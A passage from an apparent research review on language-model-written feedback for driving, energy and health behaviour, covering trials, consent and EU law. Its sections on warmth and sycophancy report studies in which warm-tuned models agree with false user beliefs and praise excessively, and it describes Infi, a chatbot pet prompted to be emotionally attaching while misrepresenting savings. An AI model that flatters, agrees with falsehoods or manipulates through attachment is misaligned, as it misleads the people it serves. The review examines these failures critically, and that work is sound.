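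Jörke and colleagues suggest that a model may change how people think first and what they do later. This is possible, but four weeks is too short to check. Sniehotta's message about other people's opinions also improved everything in the questionnaire but had no effect on gym attendance. Still, Bloom doesn't show that the model is useless, because with about 27 people in each group, the study would reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect for any health message. The researchers say they didn't design it to find significant differences in activity.

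The best evidence that a model's messages can change recorded behaviour comes from a study of electricity use. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field trial that the Beijing team ran after its survey. The team randomly divided 233 students, each from a different dormitory room, into three groups. Every student got a weekly report on their electricity and hot water use for five weeks. One group opened the report as text through a link, and another saw it as an image in the chat. The third got the image plus a personal suggestion, a description of when to follow it, and a rough estimate of the savings in everyday terms. OpenAI's o1 models wrote these additions using a library of conservation advice and the student's own records.

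| Group | Electricity saved compared with before | Hot water saved compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Text report | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Image report | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Image report and the model's suggestions | 32.4% | 14.1% |

The third group cut its electricity use by 32.4%, all of which a before-and-after study would have attributed to the messages. Students who got only the text report also saved 14.1%, so the estimated effect of the rest of the package is 18.3 percentage points, or 0.56 kWh per room per day (p = 0.014). Most of that gain had appeared by the second week, and it lasted until the end of the trial. For hot water, the difference from the text-report group wasn't significant (p = 0.087), and students who got the suggestions used only about one litre a day less than those who got the image.

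The trial has some weaknesses. The researchers left 64 of the 233 students out of the electricity analysis, mostly because of missing or implausible readings, though they excluded similar shares of each group. Students copied their readings from the university's website into the chat each day, so they could have entered false numbers to look good, but the team's checks found few inconsistencies.

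A more important limitation for designers is that no group received ordinary, unpersonalised tips. Adding specific suggestions to a usage report helped, but a human-written list might have done the same. The trial also didn't test persuasion, because the suggestions were things to do at a particular moment, not arguments for saving energy. About 19% of the content in the model's messages concerned planning, compared with 0.4% in the plain reports. The result fits Sniehotta's finding about obstacles better than the idea that people need convincing. The estimated savings were also largest among students who already cared most about conservation.

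### Vaccinations, petitions and donations

Two trials about vaccinating children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, had opposite results. In the first, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, 2026) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The children were eligible for the vaccine but hadn't had it, or their parents didn't know whether they had. Some parents received no message. The others spent at least three minutes either reading their government's health information or talking with GPT-4o, which replied in its usual style or in a shorter, chattier one.

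The researchers asked parents how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. The table gives effect sizes (d) relative to parents who received no message. The 15-day figures come from ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026).

| | Straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government information | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
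| GPT-4o, usual style | 0.48 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| GPT-4o, chattier style | 0.33 | 0.11 | No clear effect |

None of the messages led more parents to click a link to book a vaccination or to report one within 45 days. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." If the team had left out the government information and asked parents only once, the chatbot would have appeared to work. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might hold a better conversation, but it would still have to outperform a leaflet that costs nothing extra to show.

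*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the second trial, which randomly assigned 180 school classes in China to a vaccine chatbot or to the usual local promotion. The final analysis included 2,671 parents. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these parents had only booked an appointment. Seventeen daughters in the chatbot group had received the vaccine, compared with one in the other group.

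Parents' willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from a little over 70%, and the chatbot seems to have helped those who were already willing. Parents in the chatbot group asked it a median of 12 questions, many of them about side effects, eligibility, cost and appointments, and 49% went on to consult a health professional, compared with 18% in the other group. In the American-led trial, parents began with an average likelihood of vaccinating of 27 out of 100, which means far fewer of them were already willing and needed practical help. The Chinese trial also had the easier comparison, since its other group didn't get a new leaflet to read.

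Models can persuade people to act on the spot. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found in two experiments that conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points.

The models and prompts that changed people's attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. People who learned more from a conversation changed their views more but were no more likely to act. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a model raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did.

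These experiments show that persuasion by a model can change what people do, but they are a poor guide to how much a weekly report will change a habit. Signing a petition or making a donation takes a minute, and people did it during or just after the conversation. A driver has to brake gently hundreds of times, days after reading the report and while concentrating on traffic. The experiments also confirm that a designer can't pick the best prompt by measuring attitudes.

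### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a persuasive report with an informative one that contains the same facts, or a report based on the TPB with one that isn't. A single trial in a driving app could make both comparisons.

Every week, the app would give the model the same kinds of facts about each driver: this week's and last week's events, where they happened, one true consequence of hard braking, how other drivers manage at the same place, and one practical step. Every report would include all of these facts and be the same length, and only the model's instructions would differ. Before the trial, the developers would follow Ajzen's procedure and interview drivers to find the belief that most discourages them from braking gently, such as that it makes them late.

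| | Without the theory | With the theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Inform** | State the facts plainly, in a fixed order. | State the facts plainly, starting with those that bear on the belief. |
| **Persuade** | Use the facts to encourage the driver to brake more gently. | Use the facts to change the belief and encourage the driver to brake more gently. |

The app would record a fifth group's driving but send them no reports until the trial ended. Without this group, the developers could learn which report works best but not whether any of them works.

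The app should assign each driver to one prompt for the whole trial. Switching drivers between prompts every few weeks would need fewer people, but the UK drivers' rate stayed low after their reports stopped, so one prompt's effect could carry over into the next. Drivers who work together might compare reports, so the developers should avoid recruiting several from the same depot, much as the Beijing team took one student per room.

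Six weeks of recording before the first report would show whether driving was already improving. Six months of reports and two months without them would show whether any benefit faded. The developers should choose one measure of unsafe driving in advance, so that they can't decide afterwards which weeks to exclude, as happened with SaferDrive. They should also read a sample of the reports, because different prompts can produce much the same text. A short questionnaire on the TPB's variables, given before the reports start and again halfway through, would show whether the belief changed and whether that change accounts for any improvement in driving.

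The number of drivers depends mainly on how small a difference the trial should detect. A standard formula gives the number needed on each side of a comparison:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The correlation between a driver's rate before and during the reports is r, and the stronger it is, the fewer drivers the trial needs. If r is 0.7, a guess that the Aberdeen researchers could check against their own data, the formula comes to about 8 / d².

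The electricity trial suggests plausible values for d. Across electricity and hot water, the model's suggestions reduced use by 0.25 standard deviations compared with the text report and by 0.17 compared with the image. Prompts that differ only in wording will probably differ less in their effects, so the table also includes 0.10. The table assumes five groups of equal size and the loss of 27% of drivers, the same share as in the electricity analysis.

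| Difference to detect (d) | Drivers on each side of a comparison | Drivers who finish, all five groups | Drivers to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 128 | 320 | About 440 |
| 0.17 | 277 | 693 | About 950 |
| 0.10 | 800 | 2,000 | About 2,700 |

The developers would use each of the four report groups in two comparisons. To test persuasion, they would compare the two persuasive prompts with the two informative ones, and to test the theory, they would compare the two columns. They would need about four times as many drivers to find out whether the theory helps persuasion more than it helps information, for a difference of the same size. If r were 0.5 instead of 0.7, every figure in the table would rise by nearly half.

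These numbers are far larger than the 54 and 30 drivers in the Aberdeen studies, but an insurer could recruit that many people. The six-month trial of AI-written coaching messages that Kinnear describes had 5,000 customers.

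## What a supportive tone does, and whether it stays truthful

Designers have a reason to want a supportive tone even if it doesn't change how people drive. Feedback about a person's failings can be upsetting, and accurate feedback is harder to dismiss than inaccurate feedback.

### When accurate feedback hurts

In the early 2000s, Reiter's group built SkillSum, a program that tested adults' reading and arithmetic and told them what the results meant for the jobs they wanted. Most of the 230 people who tried it found it useful, but two became very upset and one started crying. Reiter recalls in *NLG texts should not upset people* that the upset users wanted such news to come from a caring person. The project's commercial partners said they couldn't sell a system that upset even a few users that badly.

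The STOP letters made a few smokers angry, because smoking was legal, they enjoyed it, and they hadn't asked for criticism. Advice can hurt too. One of Reiter's students asked nutritionists to assess ChatGPT's replies to people struggling with their diets. The nutritionists considered 15% unsafe, mostly because they were likely to cause emotional harm, for example by recommending things the person might not be able to do. Similarly, kinder wording wouldn't help a bus driver follow a report's suggestion to avoid busy roads.

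Balloccu and Reiter (2022), in *Beyond calories*, tested whether supportive reports make people feel better. They asked 81 people to log their meals in a diet app for two weeks. One group of 43 also got a weekly written report, which congratulated them on improvements and comforted them about setbacks. The other 38 had only the app's charts and figures. About 60% of participants agreed to rate how strongly they had felt 20 emotions, such as pride and guilt, over the past week.

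Positive feelings rose more in the report group during the second week, and negative feelings fell more over the whole experiment (p = 0.04 for each). The reports had no detectable effect on diet. In the report group, 42% of people moved closer to their calorie target, compared with 23% of the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.23).

The result for negative feelings is weaker than it looks. People always filled in the questionnaire before receiving that week's report, so their first-week answers can't reflect any report. Yet the report group's negative score had already fallen by about two points by then, while the other group's had barely changed. The second-week result for positive feelings is better evidence that the reports had an effect, but it doesn't show that the tone was responsible. The reports also explained the figures and picked out the two nutrients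 furthest from target, which may have been a relief to people who would otherwise have had to interpret charts.

### Commands, suggestions and slips

Designers also use a supportive tone to avoid reactance, the anger and resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to choose. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, compared three ways for a chatbot to correct someone. Each of their 158 American participants imagined two situations, such as planning a fast-food dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and told the chatbot what they intended to do. GPT-4o then replied in one of three styles:

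- **Direct:** an order to drop the plan and do something else, such as saving the money instead of spending it on a bigger television.
- **Polite:** a suggestion that acknowledged the person's right to choose, such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal".
- **Verbal leakage:** a reply that seemed to let a criticism slip out and then corrected itself, with hesitations such as "um" and "I mean".

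| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Perceived threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Replies in which people said they would change | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Replies in which people said it had no effect | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The polite chatbot produced the least anger and the smallest sense of threat, and people found it the most persuasive. Many found it bland, though, and some found it patronising. The direct chatbot made some people want to do the opposite of what it advised. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm" while knowing that its advice was correct. The slips seemed funny and human to some people and rude to others.

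These results support suggestions over commands, but they are weaker evidence about politeness itself. In the published examples, the polite messages often include a reason, such as better health or lower emissions, while the direct ones only give orders. A blunt message with a good reason might have done better. Even the polite style scored below the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale. People also described what they would do in an imagined situation, and a single researcher judged from their answers whether they would change.

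Politeness doesn't always work best. Cox and colleagues cite a study in which an impolite exercise robot made people feel more competitive and work harder. They also cite research in which more people complied when reminded that they were free to refuse than when given a direct or polite request. A driving report could add "it's up to you" to a plain recommendation without softening the facts.

### Rules for the facts, a model for the wording

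The UK app DRIVINGBEACON shows how a designer can vary tone while limiting what the model can alter. Its developers surveyed 30 drivers, held focus groups with 13 of them, and interviewed ten drivers, four police officers and two instructors. Participants expected harsh or judgemental language to discourage drivers, and preferred neutral, practical wording.

Rules select the incidents and advice, so the driver's profile is meant to affect only the wording. A driver who prefers friendly feedback gets friendlier sentences, but Thompson and colleagues explain that a profile can't remove an event. Anyone who doubts a statement can trace it to a trip record or a rule. Drivers in the field study described the reports as non-blaming but also said that references to speeding near a school made an incident feel serious, so a gentle report can still be frank about danger.

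Telling the model to preserve the facts doesn't guarantee that it will, especially since the app used the old GPT-3.5. A simple program could check that every number in the draft appears in the final report, but it couldn't detect a change of emphasis. The published report to the young man who drove at 86 mph says that braking harshly only once "shows some awareness of the road ahead". The count is correct, but one hard stop in 12 motorway miles doesn't show that he was paying attention, particularly as he used his phone for two of those miles.

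The profile itself could also influence the substance of the feedback. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four language models, including GPT-3.5, for feedback on 600 essays by American eighth graders. They then repeated the request with one added sentence about the student, for example that the student was Black or had a learning disability. Feedback on the same essays often contained more praise and less substantive criticism when the student was described by race, language or disability.

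A driver's age group or sensitivity to stress could have a similar effect, though DRIVINGBEACON leaves less room for it. The models in the essay study selected what to criticise as well as how to phrase it, whereas the UK app's rules select what to criticise before the model receives the profile. Adding a driver profile to the Nigerian app's prompt would be riskier because its model has more freedom.

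### Praise for sober driving

Rules can't make a report truthful if its data are wrong. Safe Drive Africa uses a classifier, a program that sorts trips into categories, to decide from phone data which drivers to praise in its Reports for staying sober.

Thompson and colleagues tested the classifier on 152 trips, and it classified 82.9% of them correctly. It flagged 61.3% of the trips that involved alcohol (its recall) and cleared 88.4% of the sober ones. Of the trips it flagged, 57.6% had involved alcohol (its precision). Thompson and colleagues don't publish the counts, so the ones below are reconstructed from the percentages. They reproduce all four figures.

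| Reconstructed counts | Classifier says sober | Classifier suspects alcohol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver reported no alcohol | 107 | 14 | 121 |
| Driver reported alcohol | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| **Total** | **119** | **33** | **152** |

If every trip led to a message, the app would praise 119 drivers for staying sober, though 12 of them had been drinking. It would warn 33 drivers, 14 of whom were sober. The app misses about two in five of the trips that involve alcohol, and about two in five of its warnings are mistaken.

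The true error rates could be somewhat different, because the researchers relied on drivers' own reports. A driver who drank and denied it counts as sober, so some of the 14 false alarms may have been correct. The labels also don't show whether a driver was over the legal limit, since someone who had one beer and someone who had six would both count as having drunk.

In everyday use, a larger share of the warnings would probably be mistaken. About a fifth of the test trips involved alcohol. If the real share were 5%, 50 out of 1,000 trips would involve alcohol, and the classifier would flag about 31 of them. It would also flag about 110 of the 950 sober trips, so nearly four in five warnings would go to sober drivers.

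A weekly Report covers several trips, so a sober driver is more likely to get a false warning if one flagged trip is enough to trigger it. A driver who made ten sober trips in a week would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent.

An earlier version of the classifier seemed much better. Thompson, Yi and Reiter (2025), in *Mobile Phone Sensor-based Nigerian Driving Dataset to Detect Alcohol-influenced Behaviours*, reported that it caught every alcohol-influenced trip (100% recall), but only three of the 22 trips in the test set involved alcohol. A classifier that catches 61% of such trips would catch all three about 23% of the time, so the perfect score is weak evidence. The paper also reports three false alarms in one place, but its 60% precision and 90.91% accuracy imply two.

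That earlier model used the day of the week first and then often the hour, because Nigerian drivers are more likely to drink at certain times. If the newer classifier uses similar information, its mistakes will affect some drivers more than others. It would be more likely to wrongly flag a sober nurse driving home late on a Saturday, and to miss a man who drinks at lunchtime on Tuesdays, so that the feedback praises him.

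Wrongly praising a driver is more dangerous than wrongly warning one. A man who drove home after four beers could read that his "commitment to sober driving" sets a high standard. He would know this is false and learn that the app can't tell when he has been drinking. A driver who never drinks, perhaps for religious reasons, could reasonably feel insulted by a warning about drinking, and may then ignore the report's advice about braking as well.

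Correct praise isn't worth much either, because the driver already knows whether he drank. The classifier can't tell him anything new, so the praise can only encourage him, and it does that at the cost of congratulating some drunk drivers. The developers could avoid both errors by giving everyone the same advice:

> "This app can't tell whether you've been drinking. If you plan to drink this weekend, arrange another way home before you go out."

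If they want to use the classifier, the report could describe what the phone recorded and leave the cause open:

> "Your speed varied more than usual on Saturday night. Tiredness, traffic or alcohol can all cause this. If you had been drinking, please take a taxi next time."

This message would do little harm to a sober driver, so the developers could set the classifier to flag more trips and miss fewer drunk drivers. If the classifier doesn't flag a trip, the feedback should not comment on the driver's sobriety. The drawback is that the 19 drivers the classifier correctly flagged would get a less direct warning than they do now.

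### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

In Safe Drive Africa, the false praise comes from the classifier. A supportive tone could also cause errors if making a model warmer changes what it tells people.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies in 1,617 conversations warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models further on these conversations, then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

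The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees with the claim. All but one small warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests might not notice the problem.

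The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these retrained models ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. This suggests that the warmth caused the errors, not further training alone.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, using either the original replies, warm rewrites, or rewrites whose tone depended on the subject. Training on the original replies often did as much damage as training on the warm ones. For example, Llama 3.1 8B solved 39% of school mathematics problems before training, 25% after training on the original replies, and 41% after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute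 much of the damage to a mismatch between long chats and short factual questions.

Their result doesn't explain why the cold models in the other study did so well. The two teams used different amounts of data and mostly different models, and small models may lose more accuracy from any extra training. The most reasonable reading is that warm training can make a model less accurate, but some of the loss may come from the extra training itself rather than the warmth. The models in both studies are well behind today's best, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

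Most feedback apps don't retrain a model, so the results for prompts are more relevant to them. In the Ibrahim study, a prompt asking for warmth had a weaker and less consistent effect than training. But with some models, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

Shi and colleagues found that the effect of a warm prompt depended on the model and the task. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm everywhere cut its correct answers to trivia questions from 73% to 62%. Prompting it to be warm only about emotional matters, and direct about facts, avoided the loss. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to be warm everywhere improved its mathematics score but halved its medical reasoning score. None of the prompts stopped the models from agreeing with users, which GPT-4o-mini still did in 89% of test cases under the best prompt.

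These experiments mostly test facts a model learned in training, whereas a driving app puts the facts in the prompt. DRIVINGBEACON's model can reword "one harsh braking" without relying on its training. The risk is greater when the driver can reply, because a warm model might agree with a message such as "I'm exhausted, and everyone brakes late at that roundabout anyway, so it's fine". A designer could reduce that risk by instructing the model to be warm about the exhaustion and direct about the braking.

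### Praise the reader hasn't earned

Newer models still tend to flatter. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, reports an evaluation in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

 

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured praise directly. They count praise as excessive only if it goes beyond what the situation warrants:

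excess praise = praise given − praise warranted (or zero, if the result is negative)

More praise is warranted the further a person exceeds what would be expected of someone like them. Solving a simple sum warrants some enthusiasm for a five-year-old but not for an engineer. The researchers set the exact amounts using their own judgements of 1,000 replies. Two experienced schoolteachers, judging independently, agreed with the researchers only moderately, so the threshold for "excessive" is partly a matter of taste.

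By this measure, 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.1% from GPT-5.4, both released earlier in 2026, contained excessive praise, compared with 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied more by subject than by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, where there is no answer key for judging how well the person did.

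A weekly driving report falls somewhere between the two. The number of hard stops is a fact, but whether it was "a great week" can't be read from the data, and the formula is one way to decide. A learner who gets through 34 of 40 junctions smoothly after managing 20 the week before deserves praise, and much more of it than an experienced driver who does the same as always.

Specific praise is also easier to check. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes Writor, a writing-feedback tool designed to tie each compliment to a particular achievement and combine it with criticism, so that it wouldn't flatter people. A driver can remember and verify that he "slowed early for Mill Road on Tuesday and Thursday", but not that he is "becoming a great driver".

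### A character that lives on the user's savings

Warmth can also put pressure on people. Berney, Ouaazki and colleagues (2024), in *Care-Based Eco-Feedback Augmented with Generative AI*, built a cartoon character called Infi that gets its life force from the energy its owner saves. Infi looks pale and sad when savings are low, and lively and happy as they rise. In the full version, people can also chat with it. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to act as a Tamagotchi (a virtual pet that needs care), show that it cares about the user, and write "in an emotionally attaching tone".

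The researchers randomly assigned 420 Americans to see a plain energy gauge with written tips, the same with Infi added, or Infi with the chat. Average emotional attachment was 3.17 out of 7 with the gauge, 3.93 with Infi and 4.51 with the chat. People who felt more attached said they were more motivated to save energy, and more motivated people offered more of a possible $20 bonus to an energy charity. Three months later, 268 of them reported whether they had adopted energy-saving habits, and the same pattern held.

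The experiment shows that the character and the chat made people more attached. It is weaker evidence that attachment saves energy, because the researchers didn't assign attachment at random. People who already wanted to save energy may have warmed to Infi more easily. The researchers also didn't measure electricity use.

The link between attachment and motivation was strongest among people who cared least about the environment. Berney and colleagues see this as an advantage, since ordinary feedback often fails with such people. It is also the most troubling result, because they may be saving energy for the character's sake and not for a reason they accept. One participant in the chatbot-style experiment said of the version with slips, "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it".

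Infi tells its owner that it needs them, unlike the garden in the exercise app Bloom, which simply grew as people exercised. Someone in a badly insulated flat with electric heating may have little left to cut, and Infi would look miserable however hard they tried. A defender could point out that nobody thinks a cartoon is really suffering, but its sadness would still not reflect anything the person did wrong. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined.

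Infi also misrepresents the facts it is meant to convey. In the experiment, everyone started at the lowest level with a sad character, however little energy they used. Chatting raised the level slightly, although it saves no electricity. The designers also kept the gauge from going below zero and avoided warning colours, so a household that used more than before wouldn't see the increase.

### A test for softened facts

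A supportive tone may change how a driver feels about himself, but it shouldn't change what he believes about his driving. A designer can check this by showing versions of a report in different tones to people who haven't seen the data, then asking them all the same questions about the driving.

Suppose a driver braked hard nine times this week, up from six last week, and five of those were at the Mill Road roundabout. The report could use any of these:

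> **Plain:** "You braked hard nine times this week, up from six. Five were at the Mill Road roundabout."

A supportive message might read, "You braked hard nine times this week, up from six. Five were at the Mill Road roundabout, where many other drivers brake hard too. Starting to slow at the petrol station may help."

> **Softened:** "There were a few firm stops this week, but you're getting the hang of that roundabout!"

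| Question for readers | Plain | Supportive | Softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many times did the driver brake hard? | Nine | Nine | A few |
| Was that better or worse than last week? | Worse | Worse | Probably better |
| Where is the main problem? | Mill Road | Mill Road | Perhaps nowhere |

The supportive version passes because readers learn everything they would from the plain one, along with some reassurance and a suggestion. The reassurance must also be true, so the app would need data showing that other drivers do brake hard there. The SaferDrive report that opened with a fall in speeding, although total incidents had risen by half, would fail the second question. A sample report from the diet study would confuse readers on the first question, because it includes both the phrase "an occasional lack of food" and the finding that the person generally ate about a third less than their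 target.

The designer should then vary the inputs. If the number of hard stops in the data doubles and the praise stays the same, the praise doesn't reflect the driving. Readers should still give the same answers when the data stay the same but the profile changes from "sensitive to stress" to "prefers direct feedback". A model can produce hundreds of these pairs with little effort, and people can check a sample.

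Readers should also rate how dangerous the driving was, because a report can give every number correctly and still play down the risk. If people who read a cheerful account of driving at 86 mph with a phone in hand rate the driving as safer than people who read the plain figures do, the designer should change the wording.

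## Consent, disclosure and who gives the instruction

A report can get every fact right and still try to change the mind of a driver who never agreed to be persuaded. The consent form drivers accept when they install an app usually covers data rather than persuasion.

### Recording, reporting and persuading

An app needs separate permission from a driver to record how he drives, to send him messages about it, and to have a model try to change his mind. A driver might let an insurer record his braking in return for a discount but want no messages. Another might like to see his weekly figures but resent a letter that tries to change his attitudes. The GPTCoach client who asked for a "taskmaster" wanted persuasion, but a driver could want that and still object to a company storing every place he drives.

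Permission to persuade also covers only certain subjects. A driver who asks for help with braking hasn't asked for advice about drinking or an insurance advertisement.

Thompson and colleagues report that both Aberdeen projects obtained ethical approval and the drivers' informed consent to the research. For use outside research, they call for collecting as little data as possible, clear rules on who can see it and for how long, a meaningful way to opt out, and protection against punitive use of the records. These safeguards mostly concern monitoring, so a driver could have all of them and still not know that the app's instructions to the model were to influence his attitudes and confidence.

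To agree to persuasion, he needs the facts that might make him refuse it or discount it. A sign-up screen could include most of them:

> "This app records your braking and estimates whether you have been drinking. Each week a language model will write you a letter. We have told it to encourage gentler driving, using praise, comparisons with other drivers and practical tips. Your employer pays for the app but can't see your records or letters. You can switch to plain figures, or to no messages, at any time."

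The notice lists the kinds of influence, so the driver has some chance of recognising a comparison when one appears. This partly addresses Bovens's concern that people may know an organisation uses a type of influence without being able to spot each instance.

Many people will accept the screen without reading it. A stricter design would send plain figures by default and persuasive letters only to drivers who switch them on. The drawback, as with giving advice only on request, is that the drivers who most need a letter may never ask for one.

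Users should be able to stop the feedback without being persuaded to continue. If a driver tries to turn the letters off, an AI-written reply that his passengers are counting on him uses the same kind of persuasion he is trying to stop.

### Who pays for the message

Of the 54 drivers in the Nigerian study, 27 were commercial drivers, 13 drove for a company and 14 drove privately. Gentler driving has different benefits and drawbacks for the 40 who drove for work than for the private drivers. In the study, researchers wrote the instructions, and a Nigerian public education fund paid for Thompson's doctoral work. A version for sale would need a customer, which might be an employer, an insurer or the state.

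A private driver pays for his own fuel and repairs, so the app's goal is at least close to one he might have. He could still disagree about how much extra time gentle driving is worth.

A company driver's employer collects most of the savings on fuel and repairs, and it may also set the timetable that makes him hurry. If the report suggests leaving ten minutes earlier, he may be giving the company ten unpaid minutes a day. A message to the person who writes the rota might be more effective, but Safe Drive Africa sends messages only to drivers.

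A commercial driver who earns by the trip may lose income by driving gently, while much of the benefit goes to passengers and pedestrians. A letter that presents gentler driving as purely in his interest would mislead him about who gains.

Suppose gentler braking saves an insurer £60 a year in claims on a driver whose premium falls by £10. The sentence "gentle braking saves you money" would be true, but the driver might read it differently if he knew that the insurer kept the other £50.

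The state has the strongest claim to influence drivers because it acts for the people they endanger, but it can also fine and imprison drivers. In Nigeria, the Federal Road Safety Corps would advise the same drivers it polices.

### When the records can punish

The sample Report's sentence about accelerating harshly at 07:42 on Ikorodu Road is advice while it stays on the driver's phone. If his manager or the police receive it, it becomes evidence of when and where he accelerated harshly. His consent to coaching doesn't cover that use, even if the same form mentioned "sharing data with partners".

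Punishment would also be unfair to many drivers because the Nigerian app's alcohol classifier raises so many false alarms. A mistaken dismissal could cost a family its income, which is a more serious harm than the insult of a mistaken letter about drinking.

Punitive use would also damage the system. Thompson and colleagues trained the alcohol classifier on drivers' voluntary daily reports of whether they had been drinking. Few drivers would keep reporting honestly if a manager might read the answers, and some would leave the phone at home on days when they had been drinking. The developers would then have worse data for identifying dangerous drivers.

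A letter that opens with praise and offers help encourages the driver to think the sender is on his side. If the same system is also used to build a disciplinary file on him, that impression is false, even if every sentence in the letter is accurate.

European data-protection regulators have long doubted that workers can freely consent to monitoring by their employer, because they may lose their job if they refuse. Technical limits on what the employer can see therefore protect workers better than a signed consent form. Safe Drive Africa's developers chose to store and process data on the phone because mobile connections are unreliable and data is expensive. This design also makes it easier to keep trip records from an employer, although the weekly statistics still go to OpenAI to generate the Report. An employer who wants to know whether the app works could receive a depot-wide average,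 provided the depot is large enough that the average doesn't identify anyone.

### Does disclosure spoil the effect?

If driving reports work better "in the dark", as Bovens thought many nudges do, a developer has to choose between honest consent and results.

The evidence on nudges is more encouraging. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which records what treatment someone wants if they become too ill to say. One option was already selected, favouring either longer life or greater comfort. The researchers told people about this either before they chose or afterwards, with a chance to revise. The preselected option still influenced their choices.

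Kroese, Marchiori and de Ridder (2016), in *Nudging Healthy Food Choices*, tested something close to the cafeteria sign that Bovens imagined. They moved healthy food next to the till in two railway-station snack shops, and in one of them they also put up a sign explaining why. Both shops sold more healthy food that week than a third shop that had changed nothing. The sign made no difference, but with only one shop in each condition, a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

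In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns and colleagues (2018) set a default contribution to climate protection. Telling people about the default's likely influence, its purpose, or both did not significantly weaken its effect.

A preselected option works partly because changing it takes effort, and knowing about the default doesn't remove that effort. A driving report lacks this advantage because the driver has to do something new. These studies are therefore better evidence that defaults can still work when disclosed than that disclosure doesn't weaken a persuasive letter.

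Experiments on text written by language models are more directly relevant. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a model-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

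Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with conversations. Their 955 participants each discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a model that argued against it. People lost about as much confidence in the belief when the researchers called the model an AI tool as when they called it a human expert.

Both experiments disclosed who wrote the text, but not what the writer had been asked to do. Telling readers that an AI wrote a message does not warn them that it was instructed to persuade them. An AI label may also weaken arguments about policy less than it weakens warmth. A driver who learns that a program wrote "I want to start by commending you" may stop caring about the compliment, but still believe that hard braking gives the car behind less time to stop.

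If a sentence stops working after disclosure, critics can object that it relied on hidden influence. If it keeps working, the developer has no practical reason to hide anything. An influence can still be disrespectful after it is disclosed, though. For example, a preselected option can go on exploiting people's inertia after they have read about it.

The driving trial outlined earlier could easily test this if the letters to a random half of the drivers included a line about the model and the instruction it was given.

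### What European law forbids

Anyone offering a similar app to drivers in Ireland or Germany would have to comply with the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, though Nigeria and the United Kingdom are outside the EU. Article 5 of the Act has banned certain practices, including some kinds of manipulation, since February 2025. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

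The ban on manipulation applies only if all four of these conditions hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers the app's developer and also an employer who has drivers use it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques work below awareness, deceptive ones present false or misleading information, and manipulative ones influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, often by exploiting a bias or weakness.
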